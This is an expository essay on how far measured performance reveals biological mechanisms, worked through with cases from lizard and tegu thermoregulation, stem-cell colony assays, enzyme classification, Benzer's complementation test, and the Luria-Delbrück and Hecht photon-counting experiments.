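# Characterising biological systems by their observable performance, and what this leaves unexplained about their mechanisms

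## Performance, mechanism and the difference between describing and explaining

Biologists often characterise a biological system by what they can observe it doing. They describe an enzyme by the reaction it speeds up, and an animal by the conditions it tolerates or the problems it solves. They can usually measure these things long before they know how the system works, and sometimes they never find out. This raises the problem of how much anyone can learn about a system's workings from a record of how well it does something. Physiologists and students of animal behaviour have long faced this problem, and people who judge artificial intelligence (AI) systems by their test results now face it too.

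### Two ways of staying near 37 °C

Body temperature is a convenient first case. In *A heterogeneous thermal environment enables remarkable behavioral thermoregulation in Uta stansburiana*, Goller, Goller and French (2014) used an infrared camera to film 23 side-blotched lizards, desert animals weighing about four grams, on an island in Utah's Great Salt Lake. The lizards lived on boulders where the warmest and coolest spots within a lizard's reach at any one moment differed by 11 °C on average, and the hottest rock reached 60 °C. The lizards' body temperatures averaged 37.2 °C, with a standard deviation of 2.9 °C.

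Mammals that are active by day average 37.3 °C, according to a table covering 112 such species in *Large‐scale evolution of body temperatures in land vertebrates*. The lizard figure pools thousands of images of one small population, while the mammal figure is an average of species averages and does not show how much any single animal's temperature varies. A mammal's core temperature generally varies less than the lizards' did, but someone who had only the two daytime averages could not tell which came from the animal that heats itself.

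The lizard controls its body temperature by where it sits. The animals that Goller and colleagues filmed stayed on one perch for 10 to 100 minutes and rarely shuttled back and forth, apparently because a suitable spot was always close by. Their bodies were warmer than the perch on cool rock and cooler than the perch on very hot rock. Leopard lizards are closer to the textbook picture of moving in and out of the sun. *Habitat heterogeneity affects the thermal ecology of an endangered lizard* describes them moving from their burrows to open ground and later back under shrubs or below ground. Their preferred body temperature was 33.2 to 37.9 °C. They stayed within this range in May and were slightly above it for most of their active hours in June and July.

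A mammal produces its own heat. Its gut, liver, kidneys, heart and lungs give off far more heat than a reptile's and contain more mitochondria (the cell structures that release energy from food), as noted in a formal comment on a 2016 paper about dinosaur metabolism. Biologists call an animal that relies on its own heat an endotherm, and one that relies on outside heat an ectotherm.

Without the sun, an inactive ectotherm settles at the temperature of its surroundings, as *Night-time warming and prey availability interact to influence physiology in prairie lizards* describes for animals in their retreats at night, while the mammal stays warm. Removing the sun is a perturbation, a deliberate disturbance made to see how a system's behaviour changes. Here it reveals a difference between the two animals that the daytime averages could not show.

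Not all lizards fit this result. In *Seasonal reproductive endothermy in tegu lizards*, Tattersall, Leite and colleagues (2016) studied tegus, lizards of about 2 kg, at a colony in Brazil. For most of the year the tegus cooled to burrow temperature overnight, as expected. In the breeding season they stayed up to 10 °C warmer than their surroundings, although earlier calculations had put the possible difference for a tegu at about 0.2 °C. To test whether the tegus were only retaining heat from the day, the researchers moved animals into a room at constant temperature for eight days, with nowhere to bask and nothing to use as insulation. The tegus stayed warmer than the room throughout.

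Stored heat could not have lasted that long, so the animals had to be producing heat. Digestion was not the source, since most of the tegus in the comparison had fasted, and neither was exercise, since the gap was largest at rest. Changes in heart rate also support internal heat production. In four tegus that Tattersall and colleagues kept outdoors for a year, heart rate rose from 3 to 18 beats a minute between July and November while body temperature climbed from 16 to 26 °C. Ten degrees of warming normally doubles or triples the rate of a biochemical process, so warming alone cannot explain a sixfold rise, which suggests that the animals' metabolism had itself gone up.

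Removing the sun's heat showed that tegus produce heat themselves, but it did not show how. Tattersall and colleagues estimated metabolic rate from heart rate and a model of heat flow, and they did not identify the tissue that produces the heat. Tegus have no brown fat, which many mammals use to produce heat. *Muscle Non-shivering Thermogenesis and Its Role in the Evolution of Endothermy* presents the hypothesis that muscle is the likely source, probably through a molecular pump called SERCA.

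### Four terms and three tasks

Four words recur from here on, and everyday usage blurs them.

*Performance* is how well, or in what measurable way, a system does a specified task under specified conditions. "Keeps its body at 37.2 ± 2.9 °C on summer days among boulders" is a statement of performance, and it loses its meaning if the conditions (summer days, among boulders) are left out.

*Behaviour* is broader than performance and covers everything an observer can see a system do from outside, including its errors, timing and responses to disturbance. The tegu's failure to cool at night is part of its behaviour, but no daytime measure of performance would include it.

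A *mechanism* consists of the parts of a system, what they do and how they are organised, so far as these produce a given behaviour.

A *black box* is a system studied only through its inputs and outputs, whether or not it can be opened. *Mechanisms in biomedical ontology* (Röhl, 2012) discusses an engineering scheme that treats a device as a black box and specifies only the output it can produce from a given input. Inside the box are smaller devices, each of which can be treated as a black box in turn. A physiologist who traces a lizard's basking to a region of its brain has opened one box, but may treat that region as another.

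These terms let us distinguish three things a biologist may want to do with the lizard. One is to characterise it, which means reporting its performance and the conditions, as with the 37.2 °C figure.

Another is to predict it. Goller and colleagues fitted a straight line to their daytime recordings, relating the gap between lizard and perch to the temperature of the perch:

body temperature − perch temperature = 24.23 − 0.62 × perch temperature

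Moving the perch term across gives body temperature = 24.23 + 0.38 × perch temperature. A perch at 30 °C then goes with a lizard at 35.6 °C, and a perch at 40 °C with a lizard at 39.4 °C, so a 10 °C rise in perch temperature goes with a rise of only 3.8 °C in body temperature. The line accounts for 59% of the variation in the gap, which is respectable for wild animals. The equation has no terms for sunlight, posture, nerves or muscles, and it holds only in conditions similar to those in which the data were collected. For a lizard resting at night in a burrow at 20 °C, it gives a body temperature of almost 32 °C, but the animal would actually be at about 20 °C.

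The remaining task is to explain the temperature by saying what produces it. Bechtel and Abrahamsen's *Explanation* illustrates the difference between describing and explaining with cellular respiration, the process by which cells store the energy of food in molecules of a compound called ATP. In the last phase of the process, cells make no more than three ATP for each oxygen they consume. A biologist could apply this rule to case after case and get the right answer, and might even call it a law, but Bechtel and Abrahamsen say that it characterises the phenomenon without explaining why it occurs. They explain the limit of three by the layout of a chain of reactions that ends in water, along which the main ATP-forming step happens three times.

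Some philosophers of science do not accept that explanation always requires a mechanism, a dispute discussed in a later section. Describing and explaining are different tasks whichever side is right. The straight line through the lizard data summarises a pattern well, but someone can know the line exactly without knowing whether the animal makes its own heat.

### Two definitions of mechanism

The working definition above is a compromise between several that philosophers have published. The most cited comes from *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), which defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. An entity is a thing, such as a receptor on a nerve cell, and an activity is something it does, such as binding. The paper's stock example is a signal passing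 between two nerve cells. The first cell releases a chemical, which diffuses across the gap and binds to receptors, changing the second cell's voltage. If someone draws the process as A → B → C but cannot say what one of the arrows stands for, part of the explanation is missing.

Bechtel and Abrahamsen define a mechanism as "a structure performing a function" by virtue of its parts, their operations and their organisation. In their account, a mechanism is responsible for one or more phenomena. Their example is the heart, in which the chambers contract and relax and the valves stop blood from flowing backwards, all in the right order and at the right time.

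Much of the difference is vocabulary, but one disagreement matters for body temperature. Bechtel and Abrahamsen object that talk of start and finish conditions encourages people to think of mechanisms as linear, when many of them respond continuously to their surroundings. Temperature control is one of these. It has no finish, because a lizard that has reached 37 °C has to stay there. Röhl suggests a repair in which the input is any state of the system, and the mechanism returns the system to the tolerated range whenever it strays outside. Start and finish then no longer mark a first and a last moment, so a control loop fits the definition.

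The two pairs of requirements overlap in the most important respects. On both accounts a mechanism is always a mechanism *for* something, so an investigator has to pick out a behaviour before looking for what produces it. Both require parts, something that the parts do, and an arrangement without which the same parts would not produce the result. Both therefore require more than a table of inputs and outputs. Machamer and colleagues call describing a mechanism by its inputs and outputs alone "artificial and impoverished", although they grant that generalisations about inputs and outputs are useful.

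Bechtel and Abrahamsen add a caution that people do the explaining, not the mechanism in the animal, and that the models of the mechanism they use can be wrong. A biologist who says that muscles keep the tegu warm has offered a mechanistic explanation even if muscle turns out not to be responsible.

### Marr's three levels

David Marr, a British neuroscientist, proposed that understanding an information-processing system requires studying it at three levels: the problem it solves and why, the procedure it uses, and how that procedure is physically carried out. He studied how the brain turns an image into a description of a scene, but his scheme also applies fairly easily to temperature.

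A lizard and a mammal are very much alike in the problem they solve, which is to keep body temperature within a range in which the body's chemistry works well. *Janzen's Hypothesis Meets the Bogert Effect* notes that this range is fairly narrow in ectotherms, so a lizard has good reason to regulate its temperature.

*The Birth of the Mammalian Sleep* describes a procedure in reptiles that works like a switch with two settings. When body temperature falls to a lower set point, the animal starts to bask. When it reaches a higher one, the animal stops, checks its surroundings for danger, and goes off to forage or find a mate. Between the two settings it carries on with whatever it was doing, so it doesn't keep switching back and forth around a single threshold. Central-heating thermostats often control a boiler by the same rule.

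On the same account, the physical realisation includes regions of the hypothalamus (a structure at the base of the brain) and the legs that carry the animal to the sunny side of the rock. In a mammal, it would include heat-producing tissue.

A record of body temperature is good evidence about the problem an animal solves, weak evidence about the procedure it uses, and hardly any evidence about its brain. Goller and colleagues compared the body temperatures of lizards before and after the animals changed position. Cool animals tended to be warmer afterwards and hot animals cooler, with the direction of change reversing at around 37 °C. This pattern fits a switch with two set points, but it fits a single target equally well. Some of it would also appear if body temperature merely wandered at random around 37 °C, because an unusually low reading tends to precede a higher one.

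### Tinbergen's four questions

Marr's levels concern how a system works now. In his 1963 paper "On Aims and Methods of Ethology", the Dutch biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen separated four questions that biologists can ask about any behaviour, only one of which is about how it works now.

*Causation* is the question of what produces the behaviour in the animal at the time. For basking, the answer would include the set points, the hypothalamus and the muscles, so it covers both Marr's procedure and physical realisation. This is the question about mechanism, as the term is used here.

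*Survival value* is the question of what good the behaviour does. A lizard at the right temperature can run, digest and hunt. For the breeding tegu, Tattersall and colleagues list several possible benefits, including regrowing the gonads after hibernation, producing eggs and warming the nest. Occupied burrows were warmer than empty ones.

*Development* concerns how the behaviour arises in an individual's lifetime. The tegu study provides only limited evidence on this, because it shows that seasonal warmth does not depend on an upbringing in the wild (its animals hatched and grew up in captivity) but does not show how the warmth develops. To find that out, researchers would need to follow hatchlings through to their first breeding season.

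*Evolution* is the question of how the behaviour arose over generations. Birds and mammals do not share a warm-blooded ancestor, so each line evolved internal heating separately. Tattersall and colleagues take the tegu as support for the idea that the demands of reproduction and parental care drove this change, and present it as an analogue of an early stage. Evidence from one living species can show that such a stage is possible, but not that mammals passed through it.

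Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A lizard basks because warmth helps it digest, but someone who knows this still knows nothing about what makes it get up and move. People easily confuse the two kinds of answer, since the word "because" is used for both. The confusion is more tempting the better an animal performs a task, because it is then more natural to assume that the animal contains a device for that task that works the way an observer would have designed it.

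### What the temperature case leaves to settle

In the tegu experiment, measurements of the whole animal supported a conclusion about what was happening inside it, but only together with a physical fact and two assumptions. A warm body with no source of heat cools towards its surroundings. The researchers assumed that eight days was ample time for a 2 kg lizard to lose its stored heat, and that they had not overlooked a source of warmth in the room. If any of these did not hold, the same readings would fit a lizard that makes no unusual heat. Even if all three hold, the readings fit more than one heat-producing mechanism, because structurally different parts can produce the same output, a property biologists call degeneracy.

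The question for everything that follows is therefore a double one: what may someone infer about a mechanism from performance, and on what assumptions?

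## Why biologists define and classify systems by what they do

Biologists classify living things by performance for several reasons, even in fields where they know a good deal about the mechanism. They may have no other way to find what they are studying, or they may want to compare things that are built differently. Performance can also give them a workable definition, or be what matters for survival.

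### Cells that no one could recognise

Blood cells wear out, and the bone marrow replaces them throughout life. By the 1950s researchers knew that transplanted marrow could restore blood formation in an animal whose own marrow had been heavily irradiated. Some marrow cells could therefore make new blood, but they were mixed with many others, and no one could identify them by their appearance.

In 1961 James Till and Ernest McCulloch, at the Ontario Cancer Institute in Toronto, published a way of counting the marrow cells that can form new blood. They gave mice 950 rads of radiation, a lethal dose that destroyed the animals' ability to form blood. The next day they injected a known number of marrow cells from healthy mice into a vein. Ten or eleven days later they killed the survivors and counted the lumps on each spleen. Irradiated mice that received no marrow had no lumps. Each lump was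 a colony of dividing cells, some of them already recognisable as young blood cells.

The number of colonies rose in proportion to the number of cells injected, as one would expect if a single cell could found a colony. If two separate cells had to meet, doubling the dose would have roughly quadrupled the count. The proportional rise did not prove that a single cell could found a colony, since small clumps of cells travelling together would have produced the same result.

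Till and McCulloch measured how sensitive colony-forming marrow cells were to radiation without knowing which cells they were. In one experiment, an injection of 125,000 marrow cells produced an average of 10 colonies per mouse, or 8 per 100,000 cells. This average came from only six mice, because the other 19 in the group had died. When Till and McCulloch exposed the same marrow to 96 rads before injecting it, the average fell to 5.4 per 100,000 cells, so about two-thirds of the colony-forming capacity had survived.

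Till (1979), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalled that he and his colleague deliberately avoided saying what the cells were and called them "colony-forming units". The name is an operational definition, which defines a thing by the test used to detect it. Other members of the Toronto group then showed that a colony could come from one cell, that one such cell could produce several kinds of blood cell, and that the colonies contained new colony-forming cells. Till regarded self-renewal and the ability to produce several cell types as the essential properties of the stem cells they had been looking for.

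The spleen test lets researchers compare marrow samples or measure the damage done by a drug, but the colony-forming cells may not be the ones that keep an animal supplied with blood for life. Biologists settled on defining a stem cell as one that can rebuild a tissue that has lost its normal cells (Lander, 2009), which is harder than founding a colony within 11 days. According to *Deciphering the Complexities of Adult Human Steady State and Stress-Induced Hematopoiesis*, only a proportion of the colony-forming cells showed even short-term self-renewal. *Marrow Hematopoietic Stem Cells Revisited* defends the test as a good one, but notes that for a long time researchers did not accept that it identified the true stem cell.

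In both tests, a cell must divide to show that it can found a colony or rebuild a tissue, so by the time the result is in, its descendants have replaced it and researchers can no longer examine it. They can examine other cells from the same sample, but they have to assume that those cells were like the one they tested. Potten and Loeffler (1990), in *Stem cells*, add that testing a cell's abilities may itself alter them.

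The philosopher Lucie Laplane argues that biologists can test whether a single cell is able both to renew itself and to specialise by transplanting it into a mouse. If the tissue that grows from it lasts for months or years, far longer than its individual cells live, she thinks the original cell must have had both capacities. Fagan (2015), in *Crucial Stem Cell Experiments?*, replies that such an experiment establishes neither capacity for the single cell. She defines self-renewal as producing offspring that match the parent in specified characteristics, and a lasting graft does not show that any descendant matched the transplanted cell. The dispute matters to anyone who wants to say what the cell was like before the transplant, though it makes little difference to a doctor who wants a graft that lasts.

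Lander pointed out in 2009 that 45 years of work had not produced a molecular definition of a stem cell, and suspected there might not be one. In a model he describes, one type of dividing cell gives rise to a second, which gives rise to mature cells. The mature cells release a substance that makes both dividing types less likely to renew themselves. Either type can become the self-maintaining one, depending on the strength of this feedback. Whether a cell acts as a stem cell would then depend on its surroundings as well as its contents. *Towards a classification of stem cells* raises the possibility that "stem cell" is a convenient label for several distinct kinds of cell.

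### One number for unrelated enzymes

Biochemists can isolate enzymes and work out their structures, but they still classify enzymes by performance because this allows comparison between those that have nothing else in common.

The standard scheme assigns each reaction a four-part Enzyme Commission (EC) number, regardless of the make-up or shape of the protein that catalyses it. Lactate dehydrogenase, for example, is EC 1.1.1.27. The first 1 covers enzymes that transfer electrons. The second narrows these to enzymes that take electrons from an alcohol group, and the third to those that pass the electrons to one of two related carrier molecules. The 27 is a serial number for this particular reaction.

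Omelchenko, Galperin and colleagues (2010), in *Non-homologous isofunctional enzymes*, counted how often unrelated proteins share an EC number. They grouped the proteins under each number by sequence similarity, then compared their folds (how the protein chain is arranged in space), because proteins with a common ancestor can lose all obvious sequence similarity while keeping the same fold. They found 185 EC numbers that included two or more structurally unrelated enzymes, about 8.5% of those they analysed. Solved structures confirmed 140 of these, and predicted structures supported the other 45.

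The count is best treated as approximate. Of the 105 cases on the group's 1998 list, which relied mostly on sequence evidence, 28 turned out to involve proteins with the same fold. But biochemists have never tested many known proteins, so the researchers regard 8.5% as a minimum. The share was highest, at about 20%, among enzymes that use water to split other molecules. Omelchenko and colleagues suggest that such enzymes evolve fairly easily because water is a small molecule available everywhere and the reaction usually needs no helper molecule.

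A biologist can use an EC number to identify what an enzyme converts into what, and so place it on a map of the cell's chemistry, but not to work out which gene to look for. Shikimate kinase, which bacteria and plants use to make some amino acids, has one form in bacteria and another in archaea, single-celled organisms that resemble bacteria but form a separate branch of life. Omelchenko and colleagues found the archaeal form in 39 of 48 archaeal genomes and the bacterial form in only nine. Someone who searched those genomes for the bacterial gene alone would have concluded that most archaea cannot carry out the reaction.

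Unrelated enzymes can work in the same way. Chymotrypsin and subtilisin, two enzymes that cut proteins, have unrelated folds but use the same chemical steps. Andrei Osterman, who reviewed the paper by Omelchenko and colleagues, objected to wording that implied unrelated enzymes must work differently. They accepted the point and changed "mechanistic solutions" to "evolutionarily unrelated solutions".

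Almonacid, Yera and colleagues (2010), in *Quantitative Comparison of Catalytic Mechanisms and Overall Reactions in Convergently Evolved Enzymes*, compared the chemistry of 95 pairs of unrelated enzymes whose EC numbers agreed in the first three parts. They looked at the bonds that each enzyme breaks and forms, both overall and step by step. Only 42 pairs had significantly similar overall reactions, and a third of these also had the same sequence of steps. These proportions do not apply directly to the 185 cases, where all four parts of the number agree, but they show that a difference in structure is poor evidence of a difference in chemistry.

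The result also depends on how precisely biochemists describe a reaction. Omelchenko and colleagues removed one enzyme involved in making chlorophyll from their list because its two forms take electrons from different sources and so, strictly speaking, carry out different reactions. They also proposed dividing any EC number shared by unrelated enzymes into structural classes. Keith Tipton, a reviewer and a member of the Enzyme Commission, warned that this would abandon the strict criterion of classifying enzymes by the reaction they catalyse and could make the system less useful. He preferred to leave structure and mechanism to separate databases.

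### Benzer's test for a gene

In the 1950s the American biologist Seymour Benzer gave geneticists a test for deciding what counted as one gene. They could use it without knowing what a gene was made of or what it produced.

Benzer worked with T4, a virus that infects and bursts cells of the bacterium *E. coli*. Normal T4 multiplies in two strains of the bacterium, known as B and K. A group of mutants called rII multiplies in B but not in K. Benzer could therefore grow the mutants in B and use K to test whether a virus had the function they lacked.

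To test two mutants, he first confirmed that neither could multiply in K by itself. He then infected K cells with both at once, using enough virus for most cells to receive some of each. If the cells burst and released new virus, each mutant must have supplied something the other lacked, so the two mutations had to lie in different functional units. If not, both mutants lacked the same thing, and the mutations lay in the same unit.

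When two mutants fail to grow together in K, the mutations might be doing harm simply by being in the same cell. As a control, a geneticist infects K with normal virus and a virus that carries both mutations. The cell then contains the same two mutations as before, but both are on one copy of the genetic material, and the other copy is undamaged. If the cell bursts, the presence of the mutations is not enough to stop growth. Geneticists call this arrangement *cis* and the arrangement with one mutation on each copy *trans*. Benzer named his unit the cistron after the two terms.

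An invented example with four mutants shows how the results define units:

| Infecting K with | Mutant 1 | Mutant 2 | Mutant 3 | Mutant 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mutant 1** | no growth | no growth | growth | growth |
| **Mutant 2** | no growth | no growth | growth | growth |
| **Mutant 3** | growth | growth | no growth | no growth |
| **Mutant 4** | growth | growth | no growth | no growth |

Mutants 1 and 2 belong to one unit, and mutants 3 and 4 to another. Benzer's real rII mutants also fell into two groups, A and B, except for a few whose damage extended across both.

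The test can indicate whether two mutations disable the same function, but not what that function is, and it can mislead. Some proteins consist of several copies of one chain, and two differently damaged versions of the chain can occasionally combine into a working protein, so one gene looks like two. The test is useless for a mutation whose harmful effect persists even beside a normal copy, but the control detects such mutations. Two viruses can also exchange genetic material and produce a normal virus even when their mutations lie in the same unit. Benzer could distinguish these exchanges from true cooperation because they were rare, and he used them to show that one functional unit contains many places where mutations can occur.

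Biologists now usually identify genes by their DNA sequence. As Lander observes, they readily accept lists of genes for the mammoth, which no one can breed.

### What selection acts on

Evolutionary biologists also study performance because it links an animal's traits to its fitness. Legs, for example, help an animal survive and reproduce by letting it do things such as outrun a predator. In 1983 the American biologist Stevan Arnold proposed measuring a trait's effect on fitness in two parts. The first is the trait's effect on performance, which researchers can often measure in a laboratory. The second is the effect of performance on fitness, which they have to measure in the wild.

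If *z* is a trait, *f* a measure of performance and *w* relative fitness (an individual's number of offspring divided by the population average), the scheme is:

effect of *z* on *w* = (effect of *z* on *f*) × (effect of *f* on *w*)

Each effect is the slope of a line fitted to data, with the other measured variables held constant. If a trait affects several kinds of performance, the researcher calculates the product for each kind and adds the products together.

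Suppose that each extra millimetre of leg lets a lizard run 0.05 metres per second faster on open ground, and that each extra metre per second there raises its relative fitness by 0.4. These figures are invented. The effect of a millimetre of leg is then 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.020, or 2% of the average number of offspring. Now suppose that each extra millimetre also slows the lizard by 0.03 metres per second on thin twigs, where each extra metre per second raises its relative fitness by 0.5. This contributes −0.03 × 0.5 = −0.015, so the total effect of a millimetre of leg on relative fitness is 0.005.

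A researcher who compared only leg length and offspring would find a very weak relationship and might conclude that leg length hardly matters, when two sizeable effects nearly cancel out. The scheme also predicts that selection for longer legs should be four times as strong in a place without twigs, because the second effect disappears there.

The calculation assumes that legs affect fitness only through the kinds of performance measured. If growing long legs also takes extra energy, the researcher has to add a separate term for that. The slopes may not reflect causes either, since well-fed lizards might grow longer legs and also run faster for reasons other than leg length.

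Even correct slopes do not explain how the legs produce the speed. Different structures can perform equally well, as different combinations of bone lengths do in the jaws of some fish. Selection for performance alone would not favour one such structure over another.

### Is behaviour what a mechanism has to explain?

These are practical reasons for starting with performance. *The ontological status of behaviour* (De Marco, 2026) makes the stronger claim that behaviour gives a mechanism its meaning and should not be treated as a mere output. A biologist can't identify brain activity as a fear response, or a failure to learn, without referring to what the animal is doing and in what circumstances. John Krakauer and colleagues have made a similar argument about neuroscience.

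De Marco draws on the work of Howard Liddell, who trained sheep at Cornell University to tell similar signals apart. After long training on very difficult versions of the task, some sheep remained abnormally watchful for months or years. Liddell recorded their heart rate and breathing, but he also followed them into the barn and the pasture, because symptoms in the laboratory came and went. Heart rate illustrates De Marco's point. In the breeding tegus, a raised heart rate was evidence that the animals were producing heat, while in Liddell's sheep, heart rate was part of the evidence for lasting distress. A recording of the heart alone would not show which interpretation was right.

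This fits the cases above as a claim about where research has to begin. Nobody could have identified a marrow cell as a stem cell from a complete list of its molecules unless someone had already found out what stem cells do. The claim also holds for the mammoth, which biologists have never observed alive, because they assign functions to its genes by comparing its DNA with that of living species whose genes they have tested.

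The claim that behaviour is not a by-product is harder to accept in general, because observing a behaviour is not enough to establish that it is what the mechanism is for. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. The sound is easy to observe and useful to doctors, but it does nothing to keep the animal alive. Arnold's scheme suggests a way to distinguish function from by-product, which is to ask whether a louder heartbeat would affect survival if blood flow stayed the same.

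De Marco also argues that we cannot work out the function of complex behaviour from a description of the mechanism alone, because that description leaves out context and history. He allows that simple reflexes may be an exception. But a broader description of a mechanism can include more of the context. For example, a description of how a lizard controls its temperature would include the sun and rocks that an account of its brain omits. The argument is therefore a stronger objection to narrow descriptions of mechanisms than to explaining behaviour by mechanisms.

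Knowledge of the parts can also correct a definition based on behaviour, as it did for the chlorophyll enzyme, and occasionally it shows that the thing defined does not exist. Lander's example is phlogiston, which chemists in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries defined as the substance that any material loses when it burns. The definition was precise and applied to every fire. Chemists abandoned the idea when they tried to establish phlogiston's physical properties and found that it would need negative mass.

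## Cases in which performance revealed the mechanism

Performance can sometimes settle a question about mechanism even when no one can observe the parts. Microbiologists counted surviving bacteria to work out when bacteria become resistant to a virus. Physiologists asked people whether they had seen a flash, and used the answers to work out how little light one cell in the eye can detect. The way bacteria adjust to a new level of food revealed less about mechanism, identifying only the type of control circuit they use.

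### When bacteria become resistant to a virus

When a virus attacks a culture of bacteria, the cloudy liquid clears within hours as the cells burst. It often turns cloudy again later, because a few bacteria have survived and multiplied. Their descendants resist the virus, in many cases for generations after their last contact with it.

By the 1940s there were two explanations for how bacteria became resistant to a virus. Félix d'Herelle and many others believed that the virus induced resistance in some of the cells it attacked. Macfarlane Burnet, among others, thought that mutation had made a few cells resistant before the virus arrived, and that the virus merely killed the rest.

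Researchers could not identify resistant cells beforehand, because they could recognise one only by exposing it to the virus. Testing a survivor's offspring did not help either, since both explanations predict that they will be resistant. Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, found that the two explanations predict different amounts of variation in the number of survivors across many cultures grown separately and then exposed to the virus.

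If resistance arises on contact, each of the *N* bacteria in a culture has the same small probability *p* of surviving, independently of the others. The number of survivors then has a mean of *Np* and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of *Np*(1 − *p*). Because *p* is tiny, the variance should be almost equal to the mean. Counts of rare, independent events generally follow this pattern, called a Poisson distribution.

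Now suppose that resistance arises by mutation while the culture is growing. A mutant passes its resistance on, so a cell that mutated *g* generations before the test has left 2^*g* resistant descendants. Such early mutations are also rarer, because the culture then had 2^*g* times fewer cells. If *M* is the expected number of mutations in the last generation, the generation *g* steps back contributes:

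- to the mean: (*M* / 2^*g*) × 2^*g* = *M*
- to the variance: (*M* / 2^*g*) × (2^*g*)² = *M* × 2^*g*

The number of mutations is a Poisson count, so its variance is *M* / 2^*g*, and multiplying the count by 2^*g* multiplies its variance by the square of 2^*g*. Each generation therefore adds the same amount to the mean, but the contribution to the variance doubles with each generation further back. Over *G* generations, the mean is *GM* and the variance is *M*(2^*G* − 1). After ten generations, the variance would be about 100 times the mean.

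Most of this theoretical variance comes from very early mutations, which are so rare that a set of 20 cultures will probably not include one. Luria and Delbrück compared this to a slot machine, which usually returns less than the player puts in and occasionally pays a jackpot. They therefore also calculated the variance to expect in a limited number of cultures, leaving out these mutations. It was smaller, but still well above the mean.

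In one experiment, Luria and Delbrück grew 20 cultures, each from so few bacteria that none was likely to be resistant at the start. They then spread a sample of each culture on a plate covered with virus. Eleven samples produced no resistant colonies, and the other nine produced 1, 1, 3, 5, 5, 6, 35, 64 and 107. The mean was 11.35, and the variance, after a correction for sampling error, was 694. If the counts had followed a Poisson distribution with the same mean, only about one sample in 85,000 would have had no resistant colonies.

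The counting procedure did not cause the variation. When Luria and Delbrück took ten samples from a single culture, the counts ranged only from 13 to 26, with a mean of 16.7 and a variance of 15.

In all but one of the experiments, the results varied more than the mutation theory predicted. For the 20 cultures, the theory predicted a standard deviation of 0.94 times the mean, but the observed figure was 2.3 times the mean. A Poisson distribution would have given 0.3 times the mean. Luria and Delbrück suggested that an exceptionally early mutation could account for some of the extra variation, and that actively growing cells might mutate more often than cells in a crowded culture.

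The number of survivors could also vary more than a Poisson distribution allows if resistance arose on contact but conditions happened to make the bacteria hardier in some cultures than in others. A larger experiment provides some evidence against this explanation. Luria and Delbrück tested the whole contents of 87 cultures and found no resistant bacteria in 29 of them, or one-third. If *m* is the average number of mutations per culture, the proportion of cultures with none should be e^−*m*, which gives *m* = 1.10. From this value they calculated how many cultures should contain one resistant bacterium, how many two, and so on up to nine. The calculated distribution fitted the observed one well for these small numbers. Differences in hardiness might have produced the same pattern by chance, but there is no particular reason to expect it.

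Later experiments tested the mutation theory without relying on this statistical argument. If the theory is right, the proportion of resistant cells should rise steadily as a culture grows. Luria had tried to measure this, but the counts fluctuated too much from one culture to the next. In an introduction to a 2001 reissue of Luria and Delbrück's paper, Robert Robbins reports that researchers confirmed the rise after the chemostat, a device that keeps bacteria growing indefinitely, was invented in 1949. In 1952 Joshua and Esther Lederberg used velvet to print the pattern of bacteria on one plate onto several plates covered with virus. Resistant colonies tended to appear in the same places on each copy, and the Lederbergs could obtain resistant bacteria from the matching places on the original plate, which had never been exposed to the virus.

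The counts showed when the heritable change happened, but not what it was. Luria and Delbrück noted that the mutation might directly remove the part of the cell surface to which the virus attaches. Or it might only let the cell survive an attack, and the virus would then cause the loss. Their results fitted both explanations, though some of Burnet's observations made the first more likely.

They also did not show whether all resistance arises in this way, and some does not. Many bacteria have a defence called CRISPR, which can store a piece of an invading virus's DNA in the bacterium's genome and so give its descendants immunity. Explore Biology's *Mutations relentless drivers of evolution and disease* describes this as a recently discovered case of the inheritance of acquired characteristics. Inherited acquired immunity, which failed to explain the resistance of one strain of *E. coli* to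 one virus, is therefore roughly the right explanation for some other bacteria and viruses.

### How much light a single rod can detect

The human retina has about 100 million rods, the cells we use to see in dim light. In 1942 Selig Hecht, Simon Shlaer and Maurice Pirenne wanted to know how many photons, the smallest units of light, a person needs to see a flash. They had observers sit in the dark until their eyes were fully adapted, then showed them very brief flashes of blue-green light.

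The observers saw a flash 60% of the time when it delivered between 54 and 148 photons to the front of the eye, depending on the person. Most of these photons never affected a rod. The front of the eye reflects about 4% of the light and the material behind it absorbs about half of what is left. At least 80% of the light that reaches the retina then passes through without being absorbed by the rods. For the most sensitive observer, the number absorbed was at most:

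54 × 0.96 × 0.5 × 0.2 ≈ 5

The same calculation gives about 14 photons for the least sensitive observer. Hecht and his colleagues estimated that the flash covered about 500 rods. If seven photons land at random among 500 rods, the chance that any rod receives two is only about 4%. The observers saw the flash 60% of the time, too often to have relied on rods that received two photons, so a single photon must be enough to make a rod respond.

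This argument relies on the estimates of how much light the eye loses. If the rods had absorbed 60 photons, at least one rod would almost certainly have received two, and the conclusion would not follow. Hecht and his colleagues therefore also estimated the number absorbed without relying on the losses.

Rieke and Baylor (1998), in *Single-photon detection by rod cells of the retina*, set out how this works. A lamp at a fixed setting does not deliver exactly the same number of photons each time. The number that the rods absorb follows a Poisson distribution, with a mean equal to the strength of the flash, *I*, multiplied by the fraction of the light that has an effect, α. If a person sees the flash whenever the rods absorb at least θ photons, the probability of seeing it is:

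P(seeing) = Σ (from *n* = θ upwards) e^(−α*I*) (α*I*)^*n* / *n*!

The unknown fraction α appears only multiplied by the flash strength, *I*. If α is halved, any flash has to be twice as strong to have the same effect. Changing α therefore shifts the whole curve sideways on a logarithmic scale of strength, without changing its shape. The steepness depends only on θ, the number of photons needed to see a flash. If a person needs only one photon, the curve rises gradually, because by chance they will see some very dim flashes and miss some much brighter ones. Chance has less effect when many photons are needed, so the curve is steeper.

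The formula gives the following figures:

| Photons needed (θ) | Increase in flash strength that raises the chance of seeing it from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 times |
| 2 | 3.6 times |
| 7 | 1.9 times |
| 12 | 1.6 times |

Hecht and his colleagues compared their observers' curves with the calculated ones and obtained values of 5 to 8 photons. Rieke and Baylor give the result as 5 to 7. Either range agrees fairly well with the 5 to 14 obtained by subtracting the losses. The two methods could easily have disagreed, since an error in the assumed losses would have affected only the estimate made by subtraction.

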